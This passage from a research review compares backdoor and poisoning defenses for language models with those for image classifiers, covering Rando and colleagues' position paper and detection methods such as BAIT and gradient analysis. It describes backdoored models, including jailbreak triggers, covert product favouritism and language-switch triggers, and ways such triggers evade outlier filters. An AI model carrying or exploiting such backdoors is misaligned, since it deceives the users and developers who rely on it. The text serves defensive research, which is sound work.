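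The four explanations leave out the expense of training. A single pretraining run is so expensive that developers can't train 500 models on separate parts of the dataset, and the same would be true of an image classifier of that size. The size of the dataset also makes detection harder for Spectral Signatures, which works less well when poisoned examples make up a small share of the data.

### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

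Rando and colleagues bring many of these difficulties together in a position paper. They argue that the security problems of language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those of classifiers, and warn that another decade of research may produce little real progress. They list seven specific difficulties and check six research areas for each one. Only one area, poisoning and backdoors, has all seven.

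Some of the difficulty with definitions also arises in adversarial training, where harm has no formula and the attacker has no natural limit. Some inputs produce forbidden text without revealing a new weakness, such as a request to repeat a harmful passage. Attackers may also retrain a language model to get dangerous information, and they may not care what else the retraining damages. Studying this threat would be pointless for an image classifier, because anyone who can retrain one can simply make it inaccurate.

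Defenders need strong attacks to train and test against. Automatic searches find better attacks on image classifiers than people do, but Rando and colleagues write that people still outperform automatic methods at attacking language models. It is also hard to prove anything about a defense for a language model, because nobody can state formally what it has to prevent.

These defenses are also hard to evaluate. A defense that filters replies with a model similar to the experiment's judge can score nearly perfectly because both models miss the same harmful replies. Companies also update closed models without announcing it, so a researcher who repeats an experiment may be testing a different system. In poisoning research, a later training stage can overwrite the effects of poisoned data from an earlier one. A proper comparison also requires training a clean model from scratch, which can cost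 millions of dollars for a leading model.

The argument fits most of the seven cases but is too pessimistic about some. Souly and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and Hu and colleagues tracked a backdoor through every training stage of smaller models. Scanning for a fixed target sentence is a well-defined problem, and BAIT did much better at it than the adapted scanners.

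### Alternative views and replies

Rando and colleagues discuss four objections to their own argument. One is that the field is now studying the right problem, since tiny pixel changes were always a stand-in for real attacks. Researchers could have invented similar exercises for language models, such as jailbreaks of a fixed length, but they mostly chose to study what real attackers do, so the problems may look harder only because researchers are attempting more.

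Another objection is that forbidding an output everywhere may be easier than keeping every label correct. A classifier should output "guacamole" for a picture of guacamole but not for a picture of a cat, so the right output depends on the input. Instructions for building explosives are wrong whatever the prompt. In principle, a developer could find and block all the internal states that lead to such text, which is the idea behind circuit breakers.

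Rando and colleagues reply that dangerous knowledge can take many forms and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. They add that similar methods detected adversarial images until newer attacks defeated them. Results since then support the objection where the forbidden content is narrow, as with Anthropic's classifiers against help with weapons of mass destruction. But the objection hardly applies to a backdoor that makes a model favor some company, because praise for a product is often a good answer, so the developer has no output to forbid.

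Two other objections are that layers of safeguards may make failures rare enough in practice, and that newer models are already harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that layered systems protect users, but point out that complicated, secret systems are also difficult to test. They also distinguish between average and worst-case attacks on newer models, and see hardly any improvement against the worst case.

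No direct reply seems to have appeared. The closest is another position paper, *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025), which mostly agrees but blames the slow progress of the past decade on researchers' goals. Researchers optimized their chosen metrics, neglected rigorous standard tests, and produced improvised defenses, most of which later evaluations showed to be flawed. This diagnosis is more hopeful, since researchers can change their goals more easily than the nature of language. The practical advice is nearly the same as that of Rando and colleagues, who want researchers to state whether a paper demonstrates a real vulnerability or tries to advance scientific understanding, and in the second case to work on small, formally defined problems.

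### What carried over

Latent separability carried over from image classifiers to language models better than the filters that rely on it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in which a trigger switches the reply from English to French or German. Features from sparse autoencoders distinguished triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly. However, the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the behavior, so they may be useless for removing the backdoor. Suppressing the language switch required removing features from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its result.

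The groups can also form where they are hard to detect. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that in models with jailbreak backdoors, the trigger moves a harmful prompt's hidden representation toward those of harmless prompts. A filter that looks for outliers among ordinary prompts might not flag it. The triggered prompt stands out only from other harmful prompts, so the defender needs a set of those for comparison. The study also found that words other than the planted trigger set off the harmful replies.

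Language models also have three properties that image classifiers lack or have only weakly, and each has led to a new defense.

BAIT relies on the links a language model learns between the tokens of a target sentence. For 20 poisoned models, the sentences BAIT recovered had an average BLEU score (a measure of word overlap from 0 to 1) of over 0.8 against the real targets, while the adapted trigger scanners reached about 0.2. More prompts would probably improve BAIT further. In the model whose target began "We have kidnapped you", the estimated probability of "have" was only 0.17 with BAIT's usual 20 prompts, but it settled at 0.68 with about 300.

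Language models also repeat their training data. In 12 models based on Phi-4-mini, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the outputs matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones and covered more of the poisoned ones. Sampling a model's outputs to find its trigger works much less well when the trigger is a kind of content. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 texts from a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise, and only one was related to it. The test may understate what the method can do, because it used a single sampling setting and the original scanner uses 510. The one relevant text stood out when the researchers compared the model's internal activations with those of a second model.

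Qin, Hua and colleagues had similar trouble with triggers defined by meaning, such as a prompt that implies a certain year. They knew what the backdoor did and searched the model's internals for the circumstances that would set it off. The search worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Finally, the gradients of a language model's training examples contain more information. For a token at position t, the gradient of the loss with respect to the output layer's weights is

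(pₜ − yₜ)hₜᵀ

where hₜ is the last hidden vector, pₜ is the list of predicted probabilities, and yₜ has a 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for every other token. The same formula holds for an image classifier, but there all the examples with one label have the same y, so the gradient adds little to the hidden representation. In a language model, y changes with every word of the response. If a thousand poisoned answers end with the same sentence, that sentence leaves the same marks in a thousand gradients, which is probably why GraCeFul could separate the poison so cleanly. Answers that promote the same opinion in a thousand different wordings would leave a much fainter pattern.
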